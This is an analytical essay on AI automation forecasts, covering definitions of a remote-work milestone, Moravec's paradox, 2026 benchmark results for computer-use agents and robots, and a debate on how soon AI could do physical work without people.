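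Alexander separates what AI could do from what it does by forecasting the time between them. His "diffusion gap" runs from the first AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the point where AI actually does half of them. He gives a 50% chance that the gap lasts less than ten years. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to in use at most of them.

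Kokotajlo and his colleagues define the arrival of an "automated coder" as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader objected that no company ever faces this choice, and that "would rather" could cover anything from a company for which the layoffs would be a serious setback to one that has already fired everybody. Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with its payroll. An outsider could check that more easily, but a company could spend heavily on AI because its engineers use it all day, and still be unable to do without those engineers.

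### Six versions side by side

In the table, "open" means that the definition has no condition on the point.

| Version | Share | Jobs counted | Standard | Cost and speed | Help allowed | Could or has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Timelines* | 99% | Fully remote jobs of 2023 | Open, beyond "replace" | Open | Open | Could |
| Greenblatt | "Virtually all" | Remote workers, no year | Open | Open | Open | Could |
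| Astral Codex Ten | 90% | Knowledge-work jobs, no year | Open | Open | Open | Could |
| Forum commenter, 2026 | 50%, or even 10% | Remote workers, no year | Does that worker's job | Open | Much help with setting up, then a contractor's oversight | Could |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Every occupation, at least 90% of tasks in each | Primarily non-physical occupations | Beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Running cost up to 5 times human labour; speed open | Open | Could, and on sale |
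| Manifold, strict market | All | Remote jobs not legally reserved for people | Open | Open | None | Has |

### One AI, several answers

Suppose an AI keeps books and writes code better than the best professionals, cheaply and with no more supervision than a contractor needs, but can't negotiate live or edit video. Suppose also that in 2023 a country had 1,000 knowledge-work jobs, all fully remote: 350 bookkeepers, 250 programmers, 300 negotiators and 100 video editors. Assume each job consists only of the work in its title. Real jobs are rarely so simple, which is a problem for any count of this kind.

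The AI can do 600 of the 1,000 jobs, or 60%. It meets the forum definition at both the 10% and 50% thresholds but fails the other five definitions in the table.

If the country instead had 550 bookkeepers, 380 programmers, 60 negotiators and 10 video editors, the same AI could do 93% of the jobs. It would then also meet Alexander's 90% threshold, but still fall short of Jurkovic's 95% and the 99% question. Raising its price to three times a human wage would not change these results, because the only cost limit in the table is five times a human wage. At that price, however, the AI would fail FutureSearch's definition, which it could have met when it was cheaper.

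Suppose that firms then use the AI for all the bookkeeping and coding, and the people who did that work become remote negotiators. The only remote jobs left in the country are in negotiation and video editing, which the AI cannot do. Under a definition with no fixed year, the share of remote jobs the AI can do has fallen from 93% to zero, although its abilities have not changed. Measured against the jobs of 2023, the share is still 93%.

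Finally, its developers teach it to negotiate. It can now do 990 of the 1,000 jobs on the 2023 list, which meets the threshold in the 99% question, and most people would call that "virtually all". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition still excludes the system because it can't do the ten video editors' jobs, and the definition requires success in every occupation, however small.

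## Why cognitive and physical work are forecast separately: Moravec's paradox

All six definitions in that table leave out physical work such as plumbing. Forecasters who use them usually expect physical jobs to take longer to automate than desk jobs. The best-known argument for this starts from an old observation that programming a computer to do algebra is easier than making it pick up a cup.

### Moravec's claim

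Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) wrote that it was fairly easy to get adult-level results from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is called a paradox because one might expect a machine that beats adults at checkers to be able to do what a baby can.

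Researchers had found this out in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalled that the programs that only reasoned were about as good and as fast as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. The gap between reasoning programs and robots remained when he wrote the essay, by which time two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon were playing chess at grandmaster level.

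Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve the parts of the brain that do it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. Walking feels easier than long division because our brains are much better adapted to it and control it without our noticing. Algebra may therefore not be difficult in itself, and a fairly simple machine can do it better than we can.

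Moravec added that deliberate reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge about the world supports it. This complicates the rest of his argument, because if human reasoning depends on knowledge gained through perception and movement, a machine without that knowledge might reason well about checkers but badly about most other things.

### Erdil's account, step by step

Ege Erdil, the most sceptical of the three forecasters in *AI Timelines*, argued in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) that the paradox needs a more exact version, because a skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is an old skill, for example, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He warned that his own account was speculative.

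Erdil's estimate, like Cotra's, begins with the brain's synapses. Erdil counts about 100 trillion, each firing between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives between 10^14 and 10^16 operations a second. Cotra's central figure is in the middle of this range, and a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, performs about that many operations a second.

If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The human genome has some three billion base pairs, which come to 750 megabytes at two bits each, though Erdil puts the total at about 400 megabytes. Either figure is less than 1/100,000 of the brain's storage, so the genome can't contain the strengths of the brain's connections, even heavily compressed. It has room for a general layout, a method of learning and some instincts.

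Erdil concludes that evolution's role was like that of an engineer who designs a neural network and decides how to train it, while the training itself happens within one person's life. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so the brain's training takes between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. This slightly revises Moravec's account, in which the brain encodes a billion years of experience. The genome is too small to hold much experience, so evolution could only pass on better ways of acquiring it, along with better eyes and hands.

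Next, Erdil attributes any difference in performance between the brain and AI to computing power, data or algorithms. The leading models of 2024 already used at least as much computing power as a brain, and learned from far more data. With equally good algorithms, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so the brain's algorithms must be better at something. The brain's algorithms aren't better at everything, since many language models could read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about them.

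The brain's advantage should be greatest for skills that are old and that made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Communication fails the second condition because an unusually articulate animal gains little when the others can't understand it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees fails the first because it is too recent. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, so they should be the hardest for machines to match.

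Erdil's conclusion depends on two assumptions besides the genome argument. The first is that evolution built specialised machinery for the old skills, such as eyes and the circuits behind them. He needs this because a better general method of learning would help with algebra as much as with catching a ball. The second is that the early designs left room for improvement. He counts AI's poor performance on some tasks as evidence for this, though not as decisive evidence. That poor performance is also partly what he set out to explain.

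The availability of training data further complicates the evolutionary explanation. Erdil expects early automation where AI can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Language evolved recently, but it is also the skill with the most recorded examples. The internet is full of text but has very little data on what a plumber's hands feel. Because of this difference, chatbots would probably have arrived before household robots even if natural selection had played no part.

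### The variance rule, tried on two jobs

Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. We judge a task's difficulty partly by how far the best people are ahead of the typical person. One mathematician could well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody inherits a metabolism ten times as efficient as the average. Mathematics therefore looks harder than muscle control. Erdil thinks this is backwards, because heavy selection brought nearly everyone up to a similar, very high standard of muscle control.

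He turns this into a forecasting rule. Among tasks that people have practised for equally long, AI should first automate those with the widest gap in performance between the median person and the best.

Excellent programmers are substantially better than typical ones, programming is far too new for evolution to have shaped people's ability to do it, and sites such as GitHub hold enormous amounts of code for AI to learn from. All three facts fit Erdil's expectation that AI would automate software engineering relatively early.

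Erdil expects AI to make senior managers at large companies much more productive without taking their jobs, even though he thinks the gap is wider for them than for programmers, which on variance alone means AI should replace managers first. He argues that data on how to run a company is particularly scarce, and that there are strong social and legal reasons to keep a person in the post. The social and legal reasons affect whether a firm *would* use an AI manager, but the milestone is about what AI *could* do, so only the shortage of data counts here. That shortage is enough to reverse the order the rule gives.

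One reader of the essay objected that people vary enormously in movement too, since hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast however long they trained. Another replied that walking and running are evolutionarily old skills, but gymnastics isn't. The best marathon runners finish in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much time as a champion still wouldn't win.

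With this reply, the rule works for walking but is harder to apply to jobs. Surgery is more like gymnastics than walking, because it is a recent profession built on old abilities. If surgeons differ widely in skill, the rule would suggest that surgery will be automated early, but Erdil expects it to be hard to automate because it takes dexterity. He calls variance one signal among many, which seems about right.

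### Narayanan's objections

Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that researchers have repeated it for decades without testing it. To test it, they would need to measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plot the results.

His four-way grid shows what could go wrong with the sample. Tasks get harder for people from left to right, and harder for AI from bottom to top. The bottom-left corner holds tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers solve these every day without attracting attention. The top-right corner holds tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices, or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Serious researchers mostly avoid these because they would make no progress.

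Researchers and companies focus on the other two corners. Football is in the top left because people play it easily and robots can't yet, which makes it a good target for research. Searching the web is in the bottom right, and companies invest heavily in it because it makes people much more productive. In these two corners alone, the tasks that are harder for people are easier for AI, but that pattern might disappear if all four corners were filled in.

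This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines. Erdil doesn't hold that view either. He thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles, and that natural selection obscures the correlation between what is hard for one and what is hard for the other. The objection is weaker against a narrower claim about perception and movement. Researchers found both chess and stacking blocks interesting and worked on both for years, but chess programs reached grandmaster level while robots still stacked blocks poorly. A bias in which problems people talk about can't explain that difference.

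Another explanation, from Narayanan, is that computers do well at chess because it is a closed domain with fully specified rules. Moravec was impressed by 1970s reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in a given arrangement. But such programs broke down on real-world problems, where reasoning needs common sense. IBM's Watson likewise did very well in a narrow demonstration and failed in real-world use. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities that, as Moravec himself remarked, support it.

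If Narayanan is right, the important distinction is between closed and open problems, and desk work includes both. An accountant who computes the tax due under a fixed set of rules has a fairly closed problem, while a colleague who has to work out why a client's figures look odd has an open one. Narayanan gives reasons why AI may improve slowly at open problems. A chess program learns from millions of games with a definite winner, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. AI in medicine is also limited by what is already known. His argument removes a reason to expect all cognitive work to be automated early, though it doesn't imply that physical work will be automated sooner.

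Narayanan's last objection comes from the history of computer vision, which researchers used to cite as a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, deep learning dramatically improved object recognition. The main ideas were mostly in place in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had only recently thought of running them on graphics chips. Narayanan concludes that the paradox should not reassure anyone about robots, because a similar breakthrough could come at any time.

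Moravec could have accepted much of this. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. He thought evolutionarily old skills such as vision needed more computing power, and vision did improve when that power arrived. The order in which computers gained skills also partly fits Erdil's account, since they could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s.

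Language fits Erdil's argument poorly. He presents it as a recent skill and therefore an easier one for machines, but they learned to recognise objects some years before they could hold a fluent conversation. One can answer that labelling photographs is a small part of vision. Even so, the paradox gives at best a rough order in which skills will be automated, and no dates. The case for forecasting physical work separately has to rest mainly on how far robots actually lag behind AI that does cognitive work.

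### Cognitive work and remote work

Erdil's account gives forecasters no reason to separate remote jobs from in-person ones. His prediction is about jobs that demand a lot of perception and movement, and he says explicitly that these are not the same as in-person jobs. Teachers and pharmacists generally work in person, but he thinks their jobs don't need complex perception or dexterity. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons need more dexterity, so he expects their jobs to resist automation for longer.

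| | Fully remote | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Low demands on perception and dexterity | Accountant working from digital files | Teacher, pharmacist |
| High demands on perception or dexterity | Video editor, designer of 3D parts | Car mechanic, plumber, surgeon |

The milestone counts only the jobs in the "fully remote" column, so it leaves out Erdil's in-person examples, such as the teacher and the pharmacist. An AI that could do every remote job might already have most of the abilities these jobs require, though "most" is a guess. A teacher also has to notice when a pupil at the back has stopped listening, and Erdil may be underrating how much perception that takes.

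The column also includes remote jobs that depend on visual or spatial skill. A video editor can work from home but must see whether a cut looks right. Someone who designs machine parts on a computer must picture them in three dimensions. If the paradox is right, the last few percent of remote jobs to be automated should include many like these.

### Slower and dearer agents

Erdil (2025) later applied the paradox to remote work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He challenged the common assumption that once AI can do a task, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. He pointed out that AI's advantage has shrunk with each new kind of task it has taken on. Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but they are about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at long research assignments like those OpenAI's Deep Research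 agent carries out.

This follows from the paradox. Developers first automate the tasks the brain does badly, so the remaining tasks are increasingly those it does well. Another cause is that an agent has to generate a lot of intermediate reasoning for each action. Erdil expected agents to become slower and more expensive as people gave them work involving images, sound, long documents and many steps. He thought that automating all remote work would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it.

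He estimates that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 together performed about 4 × 10^21 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, that equals the brains of about four million people.

### What computer-use agents did in 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on ordinary computer work and gives some evidence on both the paradox and the price. It has 108 long tasks that agents carry out on a real desktop, with 31 imitation websites for things like email and banking. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

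In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the guidelines, finds the right amount on a confusing receipt, checks it against bank charges, and recovers the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, a role played by another AI model.

Yuan and colleagues scored the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI, which also tracks the results, counts a task as complete only if every checkpoint passes. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, weighted by importance. If an agent enters everything correctly except the account code, it gets most of the partial credit, but the task doesn't count as complete. Someone in finance would have to find the mistake, so completion better indicates whether an agent could take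 over the work.

In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

Newer models do much better. The data company Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, keeps the leaderboard, *OSWorld 2.0*, which lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its maximum effort setting. One entry shows 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%, and the other shows 31.4% and 68.3%. Steel, a site that tracks published scores, warns that the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that some developers changed the test or ran only part of it. Anthropic's reported 41.7% completion for Claude Fable 5.1,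 for example, was on modified tasks. The share of completed tasks has probably risen by at least half since June, but the best agents still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

Yuan and colleagues also came close to drawing the graph Narayanan asked for. They sorted the tasks by how long a skilled person needs, and separately by the average partial score of five AI models. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium-length tasks and 44.4% of those under half an hour. Contrary to the slogan, tasks that were harder for people also tended to be harder for AI.

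But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for the agents. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to problems with perception and timing. In a hotel-booking task, the agent has to close an advertisement that drifts across the screen. It takes a screenshot, thinks and then clicks where the button used to be. A person can close the advertisement without effort, which makes this the sort of case Moravec had in mind. However, the percentages imply that only nine tasks were easy for people, so one more success would have doubled the figure.

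Perception can't explain all of the agents' failures, though. Agents also have to read screens and click buttons on the older OSWorld test, where tasks take a person about two minutes, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 completing 86.0% of them. On the long tasks, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit where the work required visual precision (51.2%) than overall, but Opus 4.7 earned less. Yuan and colleagues found that all the agents were also weak at working out things nobody had told them, keeping track of many items, choosing between conflicting records and noticing that the situation had changed.

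In a September talk, written up in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Yuan said that agents often forget a number they read hundreds of steps before they need it. They also tend to guess when they should ask. Erdil correctly predicted that long-context work would be one of the things that slowed agents down. Natural selection doesn't obviously explain this difficulty, since few of our ancestors did office work such as reconciling purchase orders. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open problems fits these failures better.

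Erdil's claim about cost held up well in June. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, which comes to about $350 per completed task when divided by its completion rate. A person paid $40 an hour would cost about $64 for the median task and would normally finish it.

Since then the price seems to have dropped sharply. Steel lists an agent from Simular, a company that helped develop the benchmark, at $15.70 per task with 28.25% of tasks completed, or about $56 for each completed task. Simular reported those figures itself, and they leave out the cost of checking which tasks the agent got wrong.

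Speed has changed in a similar way. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task to score 72.6%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, needs about 75 minutes to score 65.7%. The times are simulated and cover only part of the benchmark, and the scores include partial credit, so they don't show how long an agent takes to finish a task. Taken at face value, the estimates make Astra a little over twice as fast as a person, well within Erdil's limit of ten times, but also nearly twice as fast as Sol. Agents may well start out slow and expensive on each new kind of work, as Erdil expected, but not stay that way for long.

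Agents can also avoid some of the visual work. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, often bypassing the screen entirely. This is efficient but can cause mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7, which worked more through the visible interface, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived by message. A remote worker's desktop usually has some underlying text or code that an agent can read and change, whereas a robot repairing a sink has to find the leak by sight and touch.

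## How far robots lag behind and what could close the gap

In 2026, robots could do many household and factory tasks well after training on each task in the place where they would do it. Without such training, they usually failed, even at simple tasks. Moving around was the exception, since robots already delivered food and hauled goods commercially.

### What robots could do in 2026

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on real robots at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October. An operator at each site made up a task from whatever objects were there and wrote an instruction. Two models then attempted it in turn on the same robot, without practice, and the operator didn't know which was which. Five of the eight were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction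 into movements. The other three were general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six kinds, such as stacking or handling cloth, and no model succeeded more than 13% of the time at any kind. Operators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The models completed 30.7% of the tasks rated 4 or below and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10.

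The models did much better with training data from the test site. For a second test, people steered the robots through each of 20 tasks 100 times there, and the researchers trained the five vision-language-action models on the recordings. The best model then succeeded in 82% of trials on a low-cost single arm, 84% on a research-grade arm and 94% on a pair of arms. But no model completed any of the five tasks on the fourth robot, a walking humanoid called the Unitree G1.

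Even the trained models were erratic. One opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder, while another put the marker away in 88% of trials but never opened the drawer. The second model also got a laptop's lid at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 trials, but fully closed it in only seven.

Companies report better numbers, mostly on narrower tasks. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, covers the evidence up to February. Physical Intelligence reported that its robots folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and the company's robots have folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers. Figure's humanoid sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, roughly four times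 slower than a person.

Robots still could not do more complicated work. The robot that came closest to assembling IKEA furniture could position one type of plank, and a person drove the screws. No robot had cooked pasta from start to finish, apart from specialised kitchen machines.

Rivière and Denain found that few companies had shown their robots working in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar objects. The best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence, which trained a model on data from about 104 homes, then had it make beds and put clothes in laundry baskets in new homes. The model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, though it often needed more than one try. Working in a new home may be an easier test than loading a dishwasher that is already nearly full, which nobody had tried.

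Robots move around better than they handle objects, because small errors matter less in movement. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Self-driving lorries haul ore at remote mines, and underwater vehicles inspect pipelines. Robots also handle objects well in warehouses, where conditions can be kept stable. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots picking goods or unloading boxes there succeed more than 99% of the time.

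Some people had expected faster progress. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki thought robots could reach 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world, at human speed, by the end of 2026. The best models have passed or come close to 90% on particular tasks after training on them, but they score far lower without that training.

### How many humanoids are at work

Factories have bought ordinary industrial robots for decades. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, about 5 million were in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Most of these machines repeat programmed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car.

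Humanoids are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. Many weren't doing productive work. Research institutions and companies had bought them to generate training data, and carmakers were running trials with a few robots or a few dozen per plant. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 shipments at 13,317. The federation leaves out consumer and military robots, which may explain some of the difference.

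Sales are rising quickly. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) put shipments for the first half of 2026 above the total for all of 2025 on either count. But shipments are a poor measure of how much work the robots do. Figure's best-known trial, at a BMW plant in South Carolina, lasted 11 months and involved 1,250 robot hours, less than a full-time employee would work in that time.

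### Why robots lag

Besides the evolutionary explanation that Erdil and Moravec favour, there are several practical reasons for the lag.

One obstacle is the shortage of recorded data on movement, which OpenAI ran into early. From 2017 to 2019, its engineers worked on a robot hand that could eventually unscramble a Rubik's Cube 20 to 60% of the time, depending on how scrambled it was. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2021. According to Vox's *AI is coming for the laptop class*, the engineer Wojciech Zaremba explained that there wasn't enough real-world data on movement to keep making progress.

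Developers have since collected far more robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movement, equal to one robot moving nonstop for about 11 years. By comparison, GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Xiaomi's model beat earlier ones by 10.8 percentage points on a simulated household test but succeeded only 57.4% of the time.

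Robots need to be more reliable than chatbots because physical damage, such as a broken glass, can't be deleted like a bad answer. A household robot that handles 100 objects a day and gets 99% of them right would still drop, break or misplace about one a day. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) adds that any single odd situation is unlikely, but a robot will meet many of them over its working life. It also notes that society may tolerate more errors from a slow, light humanoid than from a car because the humanoid's mistakes do less damage. Nguyen and colleagues still had to stop two of their tests early for safety, one after a single trial.

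A robot's cost per useful hour matters more than its purchase price. Rivière and Denain list the G1 at $13,500 and Figure's latest humanoid at $130,000, and a company could easily justify either price if the robot did a person's job. A $20,000 robot that runs for 4,000 hours before it wears out costs $5 an hour, but one that wears out after 40 hours costs $500 an hour, before electricity and repairs. Even the best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a charge.

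Robots are also slow, typically taking three to ten times as long as a person. Longer working hours make up for only part of this. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day, but a robot that takes three times as long as a person would do less than seven hours' worth of human work in that time. Slowness hardly matters for laundry at home, because the owner can be out while the robot works.

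Finally, the robots have to be built. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) describes one of the larger plans. The British company Humanoid would put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the German supplier's factories by 2032, starting with box handling. Elon Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report.

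### How AI that does remote work could help

An AI that met the remote-work milestone could do most of a robotics company's desk work, including its programming and much of its engineering design. It could also directly supply some of the abilities robots lack. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested a robot model that succeeded 95% of the time when told plainly what to move where, such as putting a computer mouse on a plate. When the instruction described the mouse as the thing that controls the cursor, the model failed all five times. The researchers' system, Pigey, succeeded every time. Language models can identify a mouse from that description, so this part of the gap is probably easy to close.

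General models are also getting better at controlling robots directly. Anthropic's combined score for how well its models operate several kinds of robot rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The models still couldn't control a humanoid without a separate model already trained to move it. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 and Astra made on average 12 and 11 percentage points more progress on tasks than the specialised models they were compared with, but a third general model, Grok 4.7, did worse than the specialised models in its comparison. Skill at remote work may therefore partly carry over to robots.

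Automated researchers would speed up progress further, but they would still have to wait for robots to run the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who needed 41 days to run about 11,400 attempts in the test without training, along with the other trials. An AI could design the next experiment in seconds, but someone would still have to reset the objects between attempts. Better planning reduces the waiting but doesn't eliminate it. By choosing which models to compare next, the researchers got close to their final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, instead of the roughly 1,000 needed when they compared the models equally often.

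Simulation lets a robot practise in software, where thousands of copies can fail at the same time. It already works fairly well for walking and driving. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it involves friction, pressure and things that change shape. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* gives the example of a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, which all behave differently when someone picks them up. AI might write much better simulators, but it would need to check them against measurements from real objects.

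AI could also help factories build robots faster by designing parts that are easier to make and by planning production. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, Reuters reports. To reach the 2026 figure, companies would have to ship about three times as many in the second half of the year as in the first. If shipments reached 90,000 and then doubled every year, and no robot wore out, the number of humanoids in the world would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2039. The federation expects installations of ordinary industrial robots to grow far more slowly, by about 7% a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*). A sudden boom would also need motors, batteries and new factories, which take time to build even with good plans.

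The quickest route, which needs no robots, is for people to wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. An AI and a warehouse worker with a phone camera could replace the accountant's colleague, who spends a week each quarter checking stock in the warehouse. For plumbing, an AI might diagnose the leak and talk a beginner through the repair, but the beginner would still be clumsy, and someone has to be present and willing to take orders from a machine all day. This way, many physical jobs would no longer need expertise, but each would still take a person's time. The recordings might also help train robots, since Rintamaki counts first-person video among the promising sources of data.

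### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree strongly about how long robots will take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they debated in 2026 when AI could become self-sufficient, the later milestone that Cotra prefers for judging the risk of a takeover. Cotra thinks this is "more likely than not within 10 years". Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

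Part of the dispute is about whether humanoid robots are held back by their hardware or by the AI that controls them. Cotra suspects the AI. If she's right, better AI could fairly quickly make the robots that companies are already building useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, especially the hands, which need a fine sense of touch to pick something up without crushing it. He also doubts that robots will soon be as durable as human bodies, and a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out motor isn't much use.

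The G1 results give Cotra some support. People steered that humanoid through its five tasks to record the training data, so its body was presumably capable of them, but the models still failed every one. However, these were only five fairly simple tasks, and they didn't test whether the robot would last for years, which is Lee's bigger worry.

Lee expects delay mainly because robots have spread more slowly than he predicted in the past. Six years earlier he wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The robots worked well and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance, reliability and thin profit margins slowed their spread. Self-driving cars also took longer than he expected. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it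 would take to reach 99.99%.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the kind workers have but haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know particular things about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that workers are the bottleneck in chip production, so he is less confident that automating their work would be so profitable.

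Cotra's first answer is convincing for chip factories, where a lot of money is at stake. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers that make a valve or a chemical. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, so the argument again depends on how soon such robots will exist.

Lee and Cotra both consider people working under AI direction. Lee thinks a society in which AI makes the decisions and people carry them out could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cheaply. Cotra asked whether thousands of people working alongside millions of robots might be enough. Lee thought it would take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the odd jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

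Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

Lee and Cotra mostly agree about what to watch. Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids started to appear in large numbers, even with poor hands. Cotra wants to track the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoids being built, and how many people each stage of AI production still needs. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

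### Months for some jobs, decades for others

The lag will differ a lot from job to job. Stock checks could follow within months of the remote-work milestone, because the AI needs only a camera and someone in the warehouse. Automating towel folding and package sorting might take a few years, because suitable machines already exist and mainly lack training and reliability. Automating pipe repair in old houses could easily take more than a decade, even on optimistic assumptions about manufacturing. It requires robots with good hands, durable bodies and the ability to cope with different conditions on each job, and a great many of them would have to be built.

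A forecast of when AI could do the whole range of physical work depends as much on the forecaster's view of robots as on the date of the milestone. If AI could do all remote work in 2030, Cotra's date for self-sufficient AI would imply a gap of at most about six years before it could do all physical work too, and Lee's would imply at most about 46. Cotra herself says self-sufficiency is a late point, so robots might do most ordinary physical jobs well before it. The dates also depend on the milestone, because an AI that could do all robotics research in 2030 would presumably bring Lee's date forward, though he would probably still want to see robots last longer than a week.

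## How much of the economy can be done remotely

Economists have estimated that up to 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, but only about 12% of full-time employees in the US work that way. A forecast about replacing 99% of fully remote jobs could refer to either group, and the first is about three times as large as the second. The share also changes if you count tasks or wages instead of jobs.

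### Fifteen ways to rule a job out

Early in the pandemic, when it was unclear how much work could continue under stay-at-home orders, Dingel and Neiman (2020) produced the 37% estimate in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* They based it on O\*NET surveys in which workers in nearly 1,000 occupations described their jobs. The typical occupation had about 25 respondents for each question.

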